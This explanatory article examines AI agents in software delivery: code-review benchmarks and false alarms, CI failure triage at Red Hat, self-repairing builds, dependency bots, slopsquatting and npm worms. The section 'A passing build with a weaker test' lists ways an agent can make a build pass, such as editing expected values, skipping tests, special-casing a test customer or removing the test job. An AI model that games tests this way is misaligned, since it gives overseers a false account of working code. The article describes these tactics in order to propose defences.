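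On the company's code, recall fell by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues don't say whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score. If an agent had 70% recall on public code, a drop that large would leave it with 44.5% in the first case and about 52% in the second. Either way, the public scores are poor predictors of recall on a large private codebase. One reason, which explains about a fifth of the gap, is that only 22.8% of the bugs in the company's tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public ones. The researchers suggest that much of the knowledge needed to review such code isn't in the models' training data, so the agents have to search for it during the review.

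### Which bugs agents overlook

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to find out what makes a bug hard to catch. This statistical method estimates the effect of one feature while holding the others constant, and expresses each effect as an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 2.6 multiplies those odds by 2.6, which raises the chance of finding the bug from 50% to 72% (2.6 in 3.6).

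| Feature of the task | Odds ratio | What a 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.621 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.906 | 66% |
| The change mixes code, tests, configuration and so on | 0.795 | 44% |
| The diff is larger (by one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) | 0.591 | 37% |
| The change is itself a bug fix | 0.521 | 34% |
| The bug affects usability | 0.454 | 31% |

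The researchers suspect that bug fixes are difficult to review because the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to new faults. The web shop's change has this problem, and its remaining bug is also outside the diff. By these odds ratios, an agent with a 72% chance of finding a bug in the diff of a new feature would have about a 34% chance of finding one outside the diff of a bug fix. The estimates are associations, so they can't prove that splitting a large change, as the researchers recommend, would make its bugs easier to find. They do support the idea behind Cloudflare's tiers, which reserve the most thorough review for large or sensitive changes.

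When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, wrote a finding about that file in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps ran code.

Some also accepted what the change's author had written. In a task from Selenium, a browser-testing project, the author described what a condition was supposed to do in both a code comment and the pull request's description. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it. The web shop's original mistake could pass in the same way if a comment reading "free shipping from €50" stood above code that tested for more than 50. This weakness is related to prompt injection, though no attacker is involved, because the agent accepts a claim in the text it is supposed to check.

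### How much people and agents find together

Yang and colleagues also compared the agents with the human reviewers of the same changes. People did much better on maintainability problems, which make code hard to understand or modify (odds ratio 2.702). They did worse on severe bugs (0.450) and on reliability problems such as crashes (0.591). This suggests that people and agents could sensibly divide the work, but the way the researchers found the bugs may explain some of the difference. A bug counts as missed by people if someone reported it later, and users are more likely to report a crash than a confusing function, so maintainability problems that every reviewer overlooked may never enter the benchmark.

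By the benchmark's design, people caught half of the public bugs. If an agent reviews the same changes, it can add the ones that they missed. Opus 5 found 64.2% of those, so the two together would find

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821,

or 82.1%. The researchers present this as an opportunity for people and agents to review together, and it is 10 points better than the agent alone.

The sum is correct only if people still catch everything they caught before the agent was introduced. They may read less carefully after an agent has reviewed the change. Suppose they catch only half of the bugs they used to catch, and that their misses are independent of the agent's. Opus 5 misses 20.4% of the bugs in the half of the benchmark that people used to catch, so the person and agent together would miss 0.5 × 20.4%, or 10.2%, of them. They would find 89.8% of the bugs in that half and 64.2% in the other,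 or about 77% overall. If people stopped finding any bugs, the total would be the agent's own 71.9%. Yang and colleagues don't calculate these last two cases, which are worked out here from their recall figures.

The benchmark includes only bugs that someone has already noticed, so these percentages are not shares of all bugs in the software. The researchers conclude that their results support unsupervised operation only for narrow, low-consequence changes, and that an accountable person should make the final decision on the rest.

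### False alarms on changes without bugs

Every task in CRBugBench contains a bug, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent reports a bug in a correct change. The judges also didn't assess findings that didn't match the known bug. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and at most one or two of them were likely to concern the known bug. The others may have been further bugs, trivial remarks or mistakes.

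A team can't work out an agent's precision from its recall alone. In an invented example, a team reviews 100 changes, 10 of which contain a bug. Its agent has 72% recall and raises false alarms on 20% of the clean changes. On average, it flags 7.2 of the 10 faulty changes and 18 of the 90 clean ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is about 29%. If 50 of the 100 changes had bugs, the same agent would average 36 real alarms and 10 false ones, and its precision would be about 78%. A precision figure from another team may therefore not apply to a team's own code.

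High precision matters if an agent can block changes, and high recall matters if it can approve them. If the agent in the first case could block changes, it would hold up 18 good ones to stop 7 bad ones. If it could approve them, the 75 changes it didn't flag would include about 3 with bugs. The risk of a bug in an approved change would be about 4%, down from 10% before review, which is useful but perhaps not enough for code that handles payments.

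In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) did measure false alarms. They had three newer Claude models review 90 patches written by AI agents for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the project's benchmark tests, but by a stricter standard 55 were wrong and 35 correct. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 2 of the correct patches (6%) and the smaller Haiku 5.5 rejected 7 (20%), the same rate as in the invented case. The next table applies the models' error rates to 100 changes with 10 bugs.

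| Reviewer | Faulty changes flagged, of 10 | Clean changes flagged, of 90 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent | 7.2 | 18 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 5.3 | 5.1 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 3.6 | 18 | 17% |

These figures are rough. With only 35 correct patches, the true false-alarm rate of Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The wrong patches were unusually hard to recognize because each had already passed a set of tests, and the reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of them, depending on the model and its effort setting. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool of this kind, although they describe none of the settings as a strong gate.

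They also tested whether Opus 5.5 remembered the official fixes. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that it couldn't have copied from the reports. This makes it more likely that models know some of the public bugs in CRBugBench too. But knowing the fix didn't obviously help. When Opus 5.5 appeared to rely on memory, it accepted wrong patches more often than in its other reviews (71% against 46%), perhaps because those patches were harder.

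Instructions also affect false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five older models often rejected short, correct programs, and that more elaborate prompts made this worse. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), Wynter asked coding agents to review pull requests and fix any problems. Five of the pull requests had none, but agents working without outside help usually edited the code anyway. The request to fix problems may have encouraged these edits, and Wynter's company sells the checker that the study proposes as a remedy. Even so, a team that lets its agent repair what it finds should expect some needless edits, which are riskier than needless comments because they change working code.

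### Whether the comments are worth reading

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also measured how many of a reviewer's comments deserve a developer's attention, separately from how many known bugs the reviewer found. A comment counted as useful if it identified the bug or made another valid suggestion. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, scored 78.0% for usefulness but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that asked its developers whether they liked the comments would have rated the tool highly and learned little about the bugs it missed.

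The best systems in that test found about a third of the bugs, far fewer than Opus 5 found in CRBugBench. The two results are compatible because Pereira and colleagues used different bugs and older models, and the agents they built themselves couldn't run code or use tools. The study's usefulness scores are also uncertain, because the language models that assigned them ranked the systems similarly but gave them different scores.

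Crupi, Tufano and Bavota compared an older model, ChatGPT-4 Turbo, with human reviewers in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026). They took 447 suggestions that people had made in 179 pull requests and asked the model to review the same files. The model made 45 of the same suggestions (10%), or 103 (23%) if partial matches count. More than half of the human suggestions concerned the tidiness or structure of working code, so the low overlap mostly shows that the model and the people commented on different kinds of issues.

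The model also wrote many comments that no person had made, and the researchers examined 292 of them. They judged 115 to be meaningful and 68 to be wrong or irrelevant. Another 86 were generic, such as requests to double-check the change, and the researchers didn't know the projects well enough to assess the remaining 23. One meaningful comment caught a copying mistake that the human reviewers had missed. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of website addresses, but it stored the shortened second list under the name of the first. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages are out of date. The mixture of real discoveries and filler is still a good reason to check a sample of an agent's comments by hand.

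Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined GitHub pull requests written by AI agents. Developers merged 45.20% of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The study also examined the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that developers had closed without merging. It counted comments as signal if they contained words associated with serious problems, such as crashes, security holes or poor performance, and as noise otherwise. In 59 of the 98, at most 30% of the comments were signal.

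The data can't confirm Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, because the team didn't score comments on merged pull requests, and those may have been just as noisy. People may also ignore a pull request because it is unimportant, leaving only bots to comment on it. Closing a bad change is sometimes the right result of a review. The study is better evidence that many automated comments in public projects had little to do with serious faults, although a word count will misclassify some of them.

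### A resolved comment and a repaired bug

Some companies judge a review agent by the share of its comments that developers resolve. Beko, an appliance maker, reported 73.8%, as Alenezi (2026) notes in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*. This figure doesn't show how many bugs developers fixed, because they can resolve a comment without changing the code. At Cloudflare, for example, replying "won't fix" resolves a finding.

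Alenezi gives the example of a function that reads quantities. It should reject zero and every negative number, but a reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The developer first reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated but leaves the bug in place. Her next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, so it passes a test that uses −3. Then she moves the check into a separate function and corrects it. Later, someone edits that function so that it accepts zero again, without changing the lines the reviewer commented on. Only one of the four later versions is correct, yet a system that looks for changes to those lines would treat the comment as resolved from the first version onward.

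To measure such errors, Alenezi generated 441 artificial histories of small Python programs. A rule that marked a bug as fixed once the lines under a review comment had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the versions that still contained the bug. This percentage depends on how often the simulated developers made cosmetic edits or reintroduced bugs, so it isn't an estimate for GitHub or any review product.

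The proposed remedy is to attach tests to each comment and rerun them whenever the code they depend on changes. The share of remaining bugs wrongly marked as fixed fell to 11% with three tests per comment. It was 37% when the only test was the reviewer's own example, because a partial repair could pass that test.

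## Red Hat's diagnosis of failed builds and tests

When a build or test fails, somebody has to find out why. In *How we cut CI failure triage from hours to minutes using AI*, Lustosa (2026) describes a typical Monday at Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies. Eighty jobs had failed in a nightly build for several kinds of graphics chips and ordinary processors, each with a log of up to 50,000 lines. A single missing dependency could cause that many failures.

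The engineer has to read enough of the logs to understand the failures and work out which share a cause. At ten minutes per log (an invented figure), 80 logs take more than 13 hours. If they all failed for the same reason, 79 of those readings were unnecessary, but the engineer can't know that beforehand. Bui, Grintz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* that ordinary programs are little help because the necessary information is unstructured. They tested a language model on this job in the pipeline of SAP HANA, a large database product.

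### Four reasons why a job fails

A red mark on the dashboard can mean very different things. In the web shop, the main causes might look like this.

| Cause | Example | What happens if the job runs again unchanged | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defect | The checkout charges €4.90 for shipping on a €50.00 basket | It usually fails again | The developer who changed the code |
| Flaky test, which passes and fails on the same code | A test allows one second for a confirmation email that sometimes takes two | It may pass | Whoever maintains the test |
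| Infrastructure fault | The build machine has run out of disk space | It fails until the machine has space | The team that runs the pipeline |
| Broken dependency | The maintainer of the rounding package has withdrawn version 2.4 | Every job that downloads the package fails | Whoever chooses the package versions |

Companies divide these causes differently. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, groups infrastructure faults and external dependencies under "platform", and these failures usually go to the team that owns the pipeline. Its other categories are "code" and "unknown". One Red Hat team planned to sort failures into infrastructure, code, environment and flake, according to Red Hat's *Design and implement AI-powered test failure analysis*. The categories matter because a failure's label often determines who receives it.

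Rerunning a failed job to tell a real defect from a passing disturbance can mislead. A payment fault that appears in one run out of five has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of not appearing in any of three reruns. An infrastructure fault can also persist across reruns. Red Hat's *MV- AI-Driven Benchmark Troubleshooting and Root Cause Analysis* lists insufficient graphics memory among the causes of failed benchmark runs, and a rerun on the same hardware may well fail in the same way.

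An agent can't tell from the log of a single run that a test is flaky either. The log may show a timeout, but flakiness is a pattern across several runs of the same code, so the agent needs the earlier results too. GitLab's engineers are working on a statistical definition of flakiness for this purpose. According to GitLab's *CI Health Incidents*, their newer system for detecting a broken main branch produces about 91% less noise than the old one, but this figure doesn't show whether the system misses some real breakages.

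### From the logs to a message in Slack

Red Hat's tool for diagnosing failed builds and tests on Monday mornings is the Pipeline Failure Analyzer. A proposal in the company's issue tracker, *Add AI error summary & analysis (RCA) for nightly pipeline failures*, describes step by step how an agent could diagnose failures in nightly builds. The proposal doesn't mention the analyzer by name, so the finished tool may work differently.

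Without the agent, the team gets a Slack message that names the failed jobs and links to them. Engineers then open each job in GitLab, look for the right log files and rely on what the proposal calls "tribal knowledge" of the code. Red Hat also opens a ticket automatically. One that Red Hat (2026) generated in February names the commit that the pipeline had built, which updated a dependency. It includes instructions for engineers to decide whether the failure is transient or real, and to retry the pipeline if it is transient or fix the fault if it is real. The ticket contains no evidence that the update caused the failure, although that is an obvious possibility.

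Under the proposal, an extra job starts after the failure and collects the relevant logs. An agent extracts the error messages and compares them with the team's own code, including the team's patches to other people's packages. Where relevant, the agent also checks recent changes to those packages on GitHub. The new Slack message contains the original links, the quoted errors, a probable root cause with references, and suggested next steps.

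The quotations are especially useful because an engineer can search the log for the quoted line and find out in seconds whether the agent invented it. But a genuine quotation doesn't prove that the quoted error came first. In a long build, one missing file can trigger hundreds of later errors, and the agent could correctly quote any of them.

Someone also has to decide how much of a 50,000-line log to give the model. GitLab's own diagnosis feature sends at most the last 100,000 characters, according to KodeKloud, a training company. If lines average 100 characters, that is the last 1,000 lines, or 2% of the log. The fatal error often appears there, but the excerpt would leave out a package installation that failed near the beginning. In *Add gitlab agent that is able to debug job failures*, Red Hat has considered having a second agent pick out the important details first.

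Fedora, the Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, uses Log Detective to explain why software packages failed to build, and filters the logs mostly with a conventional algorithm. According to Fedora Magazine's *Log Detective in Packit*, the agent receives all the logs but uses tools based on Drain, an algorithm that finds lines with the same structure. "Downloaded file 14 in 0.2 s" and "Downloaded file 15 in 0.3 s" differ only in their numbers, so Drain treats them as one pattern, and a tool can show the model one example in place of thousands. The article reports that Log Detective passes on only a small fraction of the original text, which saves money and lets fairly small models give good results.

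Similar grouping could help across jobs. Suppose 78 of the 80 logs contain the same message about a missing package, and the other two end in a memory error. An engineer who sees two groups can start on both problems at once. If the agent wrongly puts all 80 into one group, the memory error will still be there after the next nightly build, and the team will have lost a day.

### Faster, but how often right?

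Lustosa's title gives the saving as "from hours to minutes". This is Red Hat's claim about its own tool. It covers the time for triage (sorting the failures and finding their causes) but not for repairs, and it doesn't measure accuracy. Red Hat's *Dev Platform*, a plan for agents in the nightly builds, also lists less time to identify and resolve failures as a criterion of success, but it sets no target for this and doesn't include correct diagnoses among its criteria.

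Other companies advertise similar savings. The business software company Salesforce has more than 150,000 test failures a month, and *How AI Test Automation Cut Developer Productivity Bottlenecks by 30% at Scale* describes the triage agent that Vaitla's team built for them in six weeks. A Salesforce mobile app team claims to have cut its build failure analysis by 75%. Both reductions are also the company's own figures for its own tools, and neither measures how often the diagnoses are correct. An agent that gave quick, confident but wrong answers would also shorten the analysis, at least until someone acted on them.

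To measure accuracy, a team needs failures whose causes it already knows. Fedora's developers periodically test Log Detective this way, using build logs that people have annotated, but Fedora Magazine reports no score. At CentOS, a related Linux project, Log Detective comments on failed merge requests, and developers rate the comments with a thumbs up or down. These ratings are easy to collect, but a developer who believes a plausible wrong explanation may give it a thumbs up. CentOS's announcement links to both an accurate comment and an inaccurate one.

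### Why diagnosis is a sensible place to start

A diagnosis is only advice, and an engineer can check it easily. If the agent attributes the failure to a missing package, she can look for the error message in the log, install the package and run the job again.

The low risk depends on the agent's credentials as well as its instructions. Open Data Hub's *gitlab-pipeline-debugger*, a set of instructions and scripts that lets Claude fetch and explain failed jobs, uses a GitLab token or a login stored on the developer's machine. If that token can also change code, the agent has more access than it needs. A read-only token would be safer, particularly because logs may contain text from strangers.

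Fedora Magazine says that Log Detective is meant to help people without packaging experience and probably has little to offer experienced packagers. Inexperienced users are also the least likely to notice that an explanation is wrong, so a link to the exact place in the log would help them more than a fluent summary. Fedora's developers are considering showing the extracted lines next to the analysis.

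The most serious mistake is to dismiss a real bug as flaky. Suppose that 10 of 100 failed tests reveal real defects and 90 are flaky. An agent that calls every failure flaky is right 90% of the time and misses every defect. A team should therefore measure how many real defects the agent recognizes, separately from its overall accuracy. Even a small error rate adds up at Salesforce's volume. To use invented percentages, if 1% of the failures were real defects and the agent dismissed 5% of those, it would dismiss 75 real defects a month.

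The opposite mistake, treating a flaky failure as a defect, does less harm. A developer may waste an hour looking for a bug in a flaky test, while a dismissed payment bug may charge customers twice. An agent should therefore need stronger evidence to call a failure flaky than to call it a defect. It should also be able to answer "unknown", a label Datadog uses when the logs reveal no clear cause. Without that option, an agent has to guess, and its guess may send the problem to a team that can't fix it.

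### Agents that also write the repair

Some products also repair the failures they diagnose. Nx, which makes build tools, sells one called Self-Healing CI. When a task in a pull request fails, an agent reads the error logs and a map of how the project's parts depend on each other, then writes a fix. It shows the fix in a comment on the pull request or in the developer's editor. Meanwhile, it applies the change and reruns the failed tasks. Nx says the developer can approve the fix before the rerun finishes, which is convenient but means approving it without the best evidence that it works.

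By default, a person accepts, rejects or refines each fix. Teams can also use Nx's "YOLO Mode" to apply some fixes automatically if they pass verification. Nx's example uses it for formatting and linting fixes, which correct layout and simple style errors. The team selects tasks with patterns such as `*format*`. Nx matches these patterns against a name that includes both the project and the task, so `*format*` might also cover the tests of a project called "information-pages". Linting fixes can also cause problems, because an agent can silence a warning by switching off the rule.

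The agent adds its automatic fix to the pull request, so a colleague can still reject it before it reaches the main code. If the agent adds the fix after the colleague has approved the pull request, the code host should cancel the approval and ask for a new one. GitHub has a setting for this, but teams have to turn it on.

The developer's own coding agent may also handle the fix. BrowserAct hosts a copy of Nx's instructions for such agents, which tell them to apply verified fixes, analyze fixes that failed verification, and request a rerun if the environment was at fault. Under these instructions, a fix appears to count as ready even if the end-to-end tests, which test the whole application, haven't confirmed it. In the web shop, these tests would include the test purchase.

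Elastic, a maker of search software, has used Claude Code to repair pull requests that update dependencies. According to a note in its pipeline configuration, Elastic adds a fix to the pull request only after the tasks that originally failed have passed. To save time and money, it runs those tasks on one type of processor first and expects the fix will probably work on the other. The new commit then restarts the pipeline. Red Hat describes a similar sequence for an agent on its OpenShift platform, in which a person applies the suggested fix with one click and the pipeline runs again with all its security checks.

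It is harder to establish how often such repairs are correct. Barnes and colleagues found that repair systems generally leave people to merge the changes, and they describe the public evidence on outcomes as limited. They want evaluations to report the share of failures resolved, the time this took, how often reviewers had to intervene, how often the problem came back and how many new faults the agent caused. A vendor that reports only how many builds passed after repair leaves out most of this. A build can also pass when the repair is wrong, as happened with many of the Django patches that Shen, Zhang and Wang examined.

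### A passing build with a weaker test

An agent that has to make a build pass can either repair the code or change the test so that the faulty code passes. Suppose a later edit to the web shop brings back the shipping charge on a €50.00 basket. The test correctly fails, and the team asks an agent to get the build working. Any of these edits would make the build pass.

| The agent's edit | Why the build passes | What exposes the problem |
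|---|---|---|
| It changes the expected charge in the test from €0 to €4.90 | The test now requires the mistake | A rerun with the original test |
| It accepts any charge up to €4.90 | Right and wrong results both pass | A rerun with the original test |
| It marks the test as skipped | Nothing checks the €50.00 basket | A rerun with the original test, or a count of the tests that ran |
| It gives free shipping only to the invented customer in the test | The original test passes, but real customers still pay | Review of the code, or tests with other customers |
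| It removes the test job from the pipeline | The test never runs | A rule against agents editing the pipeline's configuration |

The agent may conclude from the code that the test is out of date and change it without intending to deceive anyone. Sometimes it will be right. When the developer first corrected the shipping rule, an older test still checked for €4.90, and changing that test was the proper repair. Whether such an edit corrects the test or hides a bug depends on what the shop promised its customers.

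Rerunning the failed tasks, as Nx and Elastic do, isn't enough to show that a fix is correct. If the agent's fix includes an edited test, the rerun uses the edited test and passes. Nx lets teams exclude tasks from repair, and an example on Juri Strumpflohner's website, juri.dev, excludes both tests and deployments. This stops the agent from trying to repair a failed test. But the setting applies to tasks, not files, so it may not stop the agent from editing a test while repairing something else.

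A stronger check is to keep the agent's changes to the program, restore every test file from the main branch and run the full suite. A script can do this without a language model. If the original tests pass, the agent hasn't succeeded by weakening them. If they fail, either the repair is wrong or a test is out of date, and a person should decide which.

Teams can also protect the test files, so that an agent can't edit them or needs a named owner's approval to do so. The protection has to also cover the files that tests rely on, such as stored expected results and the settings that decide which tests run. Otherwise, the agent could leave the shipping test untouched and change the expected charge in a separate data file.

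When a test does need to change, the agent should propose that in a separate pull request, with the old and new expected results side by side. In a 200-line repair, a reviewer can easily miss that €0 has become €4.90. If the change is separate, the shop's product manager can say whether a customer who spends exactly €50.00 pays for shipping, without reading any code.

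## Automatic dependency updates with Dependabot and Renovate

The web shop also runs packages maintained by people outside the team, and new versions of these appear every week. Dependabot, which belongs to GitHub, and Renovate, an open-source tool from the company Mend, find the new versions and propose them as pull requests. The basic check for new versions doesn't need a language model. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found Dependabot alone accounts for more than 65% of dependency management activity on GitHub.

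### From a version number to a merged change

The shop's manifest lists the packages that the developers asked for and the versions they accept, such as "5.1 or newer, but below 6". Its lock file also covers indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages need. According to GitHub's *About the dependabot.yml*, Dependabot keeps everything in the manifest up to date through version updates and replaces vulnerable packages in the lock file through security updates.

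Suppose researchers discover that a package for handling dates lets an attacker crash the server.

1. The bot reads both files and finds version 5.1.0 of the date package.
2. It looks up the package in a database of known vulnerabilities. The entry covers every version before 5.1.3, so 5.1.0 matches.
3. It chooses a version with the fix, here 5.1.3.
4. It opens a pull request that changes the version number.
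5. The pipeline installs 5.1.3 and runs the tests.
6. A developer merges the change, or a rule merges it automatically once the tests pass.

Given the same files, settings and database, the bot proposes the same update, and an auditor can trace the proposal to a particular entry in the database.

The version number also helps the team decide how much attention an update needs. By convention, going from 5.1.0 to 5.1.3 (a patch) only fixes bugs, going to 5.2 (a minor version) adds features, and going to 6.0 (a major version) may break code that uses the package. But Tanaka and colleagues cite two studies of Java packages that found breaking changes in minor and patch releases too, so the tests matter even for a small update.

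Some teams have automated the whole process, from proposing an update to merging it. In a 2023 study that Tanaka and colleagues cite, 56.2% of the schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily, and other programs automatically merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests. Research from 2017 found that projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them, but merged only about a third of the requests. Developers worried about breaking changes and struggled to tell what an update would do.

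### What an AI agent adds

An agent can help with those worries. For example, it might read in the rounding package's release notes that version 2.4 rounds half cents differently, a change no vulnerability database would list.

Release notes are poor evidence that a version is safe, since an attacker who controls the package also writes the notes. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes how the published package can also contain code that isn't in the project's public source. An agent that looks for malicious code therefore has to examine the package the pipeline will install.

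An agent can also judge whether the shop ever calls the vulnerable code. If the flaw in the date package affects only a lunar calendar function that the shop never uses, the update is less urgent. This judgement can be wrong if another package calls the function, or become wrong if a developer starts using it later. It is reasonable to use the judgement to decide which of 40 alerts to fix first, but risky to dismiss an alert because of it, especially if the update passes the tests and would take a minute to merge.

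Repairing code that an update breaks is the best-studied of these jobs. *Byam* (2025) describes a system that finds the line where the build failed and gives the model the error message and the changes to the package's interface. *DepRepair* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, evaluated repairs on 95 real updates in four package ecosystems, using each project's own tests to check the repairs.

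Giving the models and agents the raw release notes and interface differences lowered their pass rates by 7 to 23 percentage points. The researchers got better results when their system first selected the relevant changes, located the affected places in the project and added guidance for that type of break. As with other automatic repairs, a pass means only that the project's tests succeeded.

### Vulnerable versions chosen by agents and by people

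Agents also add and update packages while they work on other tasks. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) compared 117,062 dependency changes made by agents and people in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. They counted a version as vulnerable if a public advisory already covered it when the pull request was opened, whether or not the project called the faulty code.

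| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the dataset | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Vulnerable versions among these | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices that had a safe alternative | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

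Agents chose a vulnerable version about eight more times per thousand choices than people did. Their mistakes were also harder to fix, because more of them required a major upgrade. Models may suggest versions that were common in their training data but are now old, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

Singla and colleagues also subtract the vulnerabilities introduced from those fixed, which gives −98 for agents and +1,316 for people. This comparison is less fair because they don't know whether the agents and people had similar tasks, and the people made almost ten dependency changes per pull request while the agents made fewer than two. Some of the people were probably doing bulk updates, which tend to remove old vulnerabilities.

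An advisory already existed for each of the 924 vulnerable choices, so a lookup in the same database would have flagged them all before the merge. A team can catch such choices with a simple check that runs on agents' pull requests as well as on Dependabot's, without needing a better model.

### Packages that exist only in a model's answer

A database lookup is less useful when a model suggests a package that doesn't exist. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the invented package names and registers a malicious package under one of them. When a model later gives a developer the same name, the package manager installs the attacker's package.

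Spracklen and colleagues published the first large study in 2025. They tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on 576,000 coding requests. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. In November he checked the package names against the live registries for Python (PyPI) and JavaScript (npm), and compared each package's creation date with the date of the model's answer. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages hadn't existed when the model named them. These rates are similar to those of the better commercial models of 2024. This time DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the others. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of up to 6.1%, partly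 because they counted correct code as wrong when a Python module had a different name from its package.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several AI companies. Within about six months, someone had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

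*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a much higher figure for coding models that run on the user's own machine. A classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names (21.7%). About half of the flagged packages existed on PyPI, and the classifier flagged them because their descriptions looked suspicious. They included a Mozilla package, so a flag doesn't prove that a package is malicious. Closer to 11% of the names didn't exist.

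Churilov tested models without tools. An agent with tools could look up each name before installing it, which would catch a package that doesn't exist yet. Once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds and the agent may treat the package as safe. The package's age, maintainer and source code are better evidence, but somebody has to check them. According to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), the security company Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing the package or its maintainer.

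Dependabot and Renovate update packages that the project already uses, so they don't invent package names. But if an agent has added a malicious package, the bots will keep it up to date like any other, so the team has to block such packages when they first enter the project.

### Shai-Hulud, a worm that looked like an update

A package can also turn malicious after years of harmless releases. In September 2025, a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 npm packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

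The attackers first used maintainers' accounts to add an install script to the maintainers' packages. Such a script runs on any machine that installs the package, before anyone uses the package. This one searched the machine for credentials to GitHub, npm and cloud services and sent them to the attackers. If it found a developer's npm credentials, it published infected versions of that developer's other packages, which then did the same on the next machine. GitHub describes a second wave that changed the version numbers so that the infected packages looked like ordinary updates, and that behaved differently when it detected a build pipeline. Build machines are good targets because they install many packages and may hold the credentials to publish more.

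New variants have kept appearing. On August 4, 2026, attackers took over the account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage package, and released a worm called ChainDrop. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) counted more than 400 infected packages. The worm's changes had the author name "claude" and the message "chore: update config", which may have looked ordinary to teams that merge AI-written changes every day.

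The infected versions also had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, the attackers had put their code into the project's real repository and used its real release process, so the record was accurate about where the package came from but did not prove that its contents were safe.

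An update bot can bring a malicious package version into a pipeline within hours. Requiring a person to approve the merge doesn't prevent the damage, because the pipeline has to install the new version to test it before the merge. If install scripts are on, the malicious script runs during installation, with access to any credentials the test job holds.

### Patching quickly or waiting

The obvious defence is to wait until other people have had time to examine a release, and both tools offer such a waiting period, called a cooldown. Renovate introduced one in 2019 because maintainers could withdraw an npm package within 72 hours and break the builds that had adopted it. Dependabot added one in July 2025. Since July 2026 it has waited three days by default before proposing a version update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

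GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* argues that waiting three days before adopting a new release is enough to avoid most attacks that use malicious package versions. In September 2025, malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages were available for roughly two hours. A review of 21 well-known incidents found that a cooldown could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious releases. But waiting also leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched for longer, and attackers can learn about them from public advisories.

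Suppose an attacker publishes version 2.4.1 of the rounding package at 09:00 on Monday, and npm withdraws it at 17:00. An unauthorized release of the coding agent Cline also stayed available for roughly eight hours in 2026. The shop's bot checks for updates every day at noon. Without a cooldown, it proposes 2.4.1 on Monday, and the pipeline installs it a few minutes later. With a three-day cooldown, the bot can't propose 2.4.1 before 09:00 on Thursday, 64 hours after npm withdrew it, so the release never reaches the pipeline.

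The same delay would be harmful if 2.4.1 fixed a hole that attackers were already using.

| Release | No cooldown | Three days for every update | Three days, except for security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious version, withdrawn after eight hours | The pipeline installs it on Monday | The pipeline never installs it | The pipeline never installs it |
| Fix for a hole that attackers are using | Arrives on Monday | Arrives on Thursday | Arrives on Monday |
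| Hidden backdoor, discovered after six weeks | Arrives on Monday | Arrives on Thursday | Arrives on Thursday |

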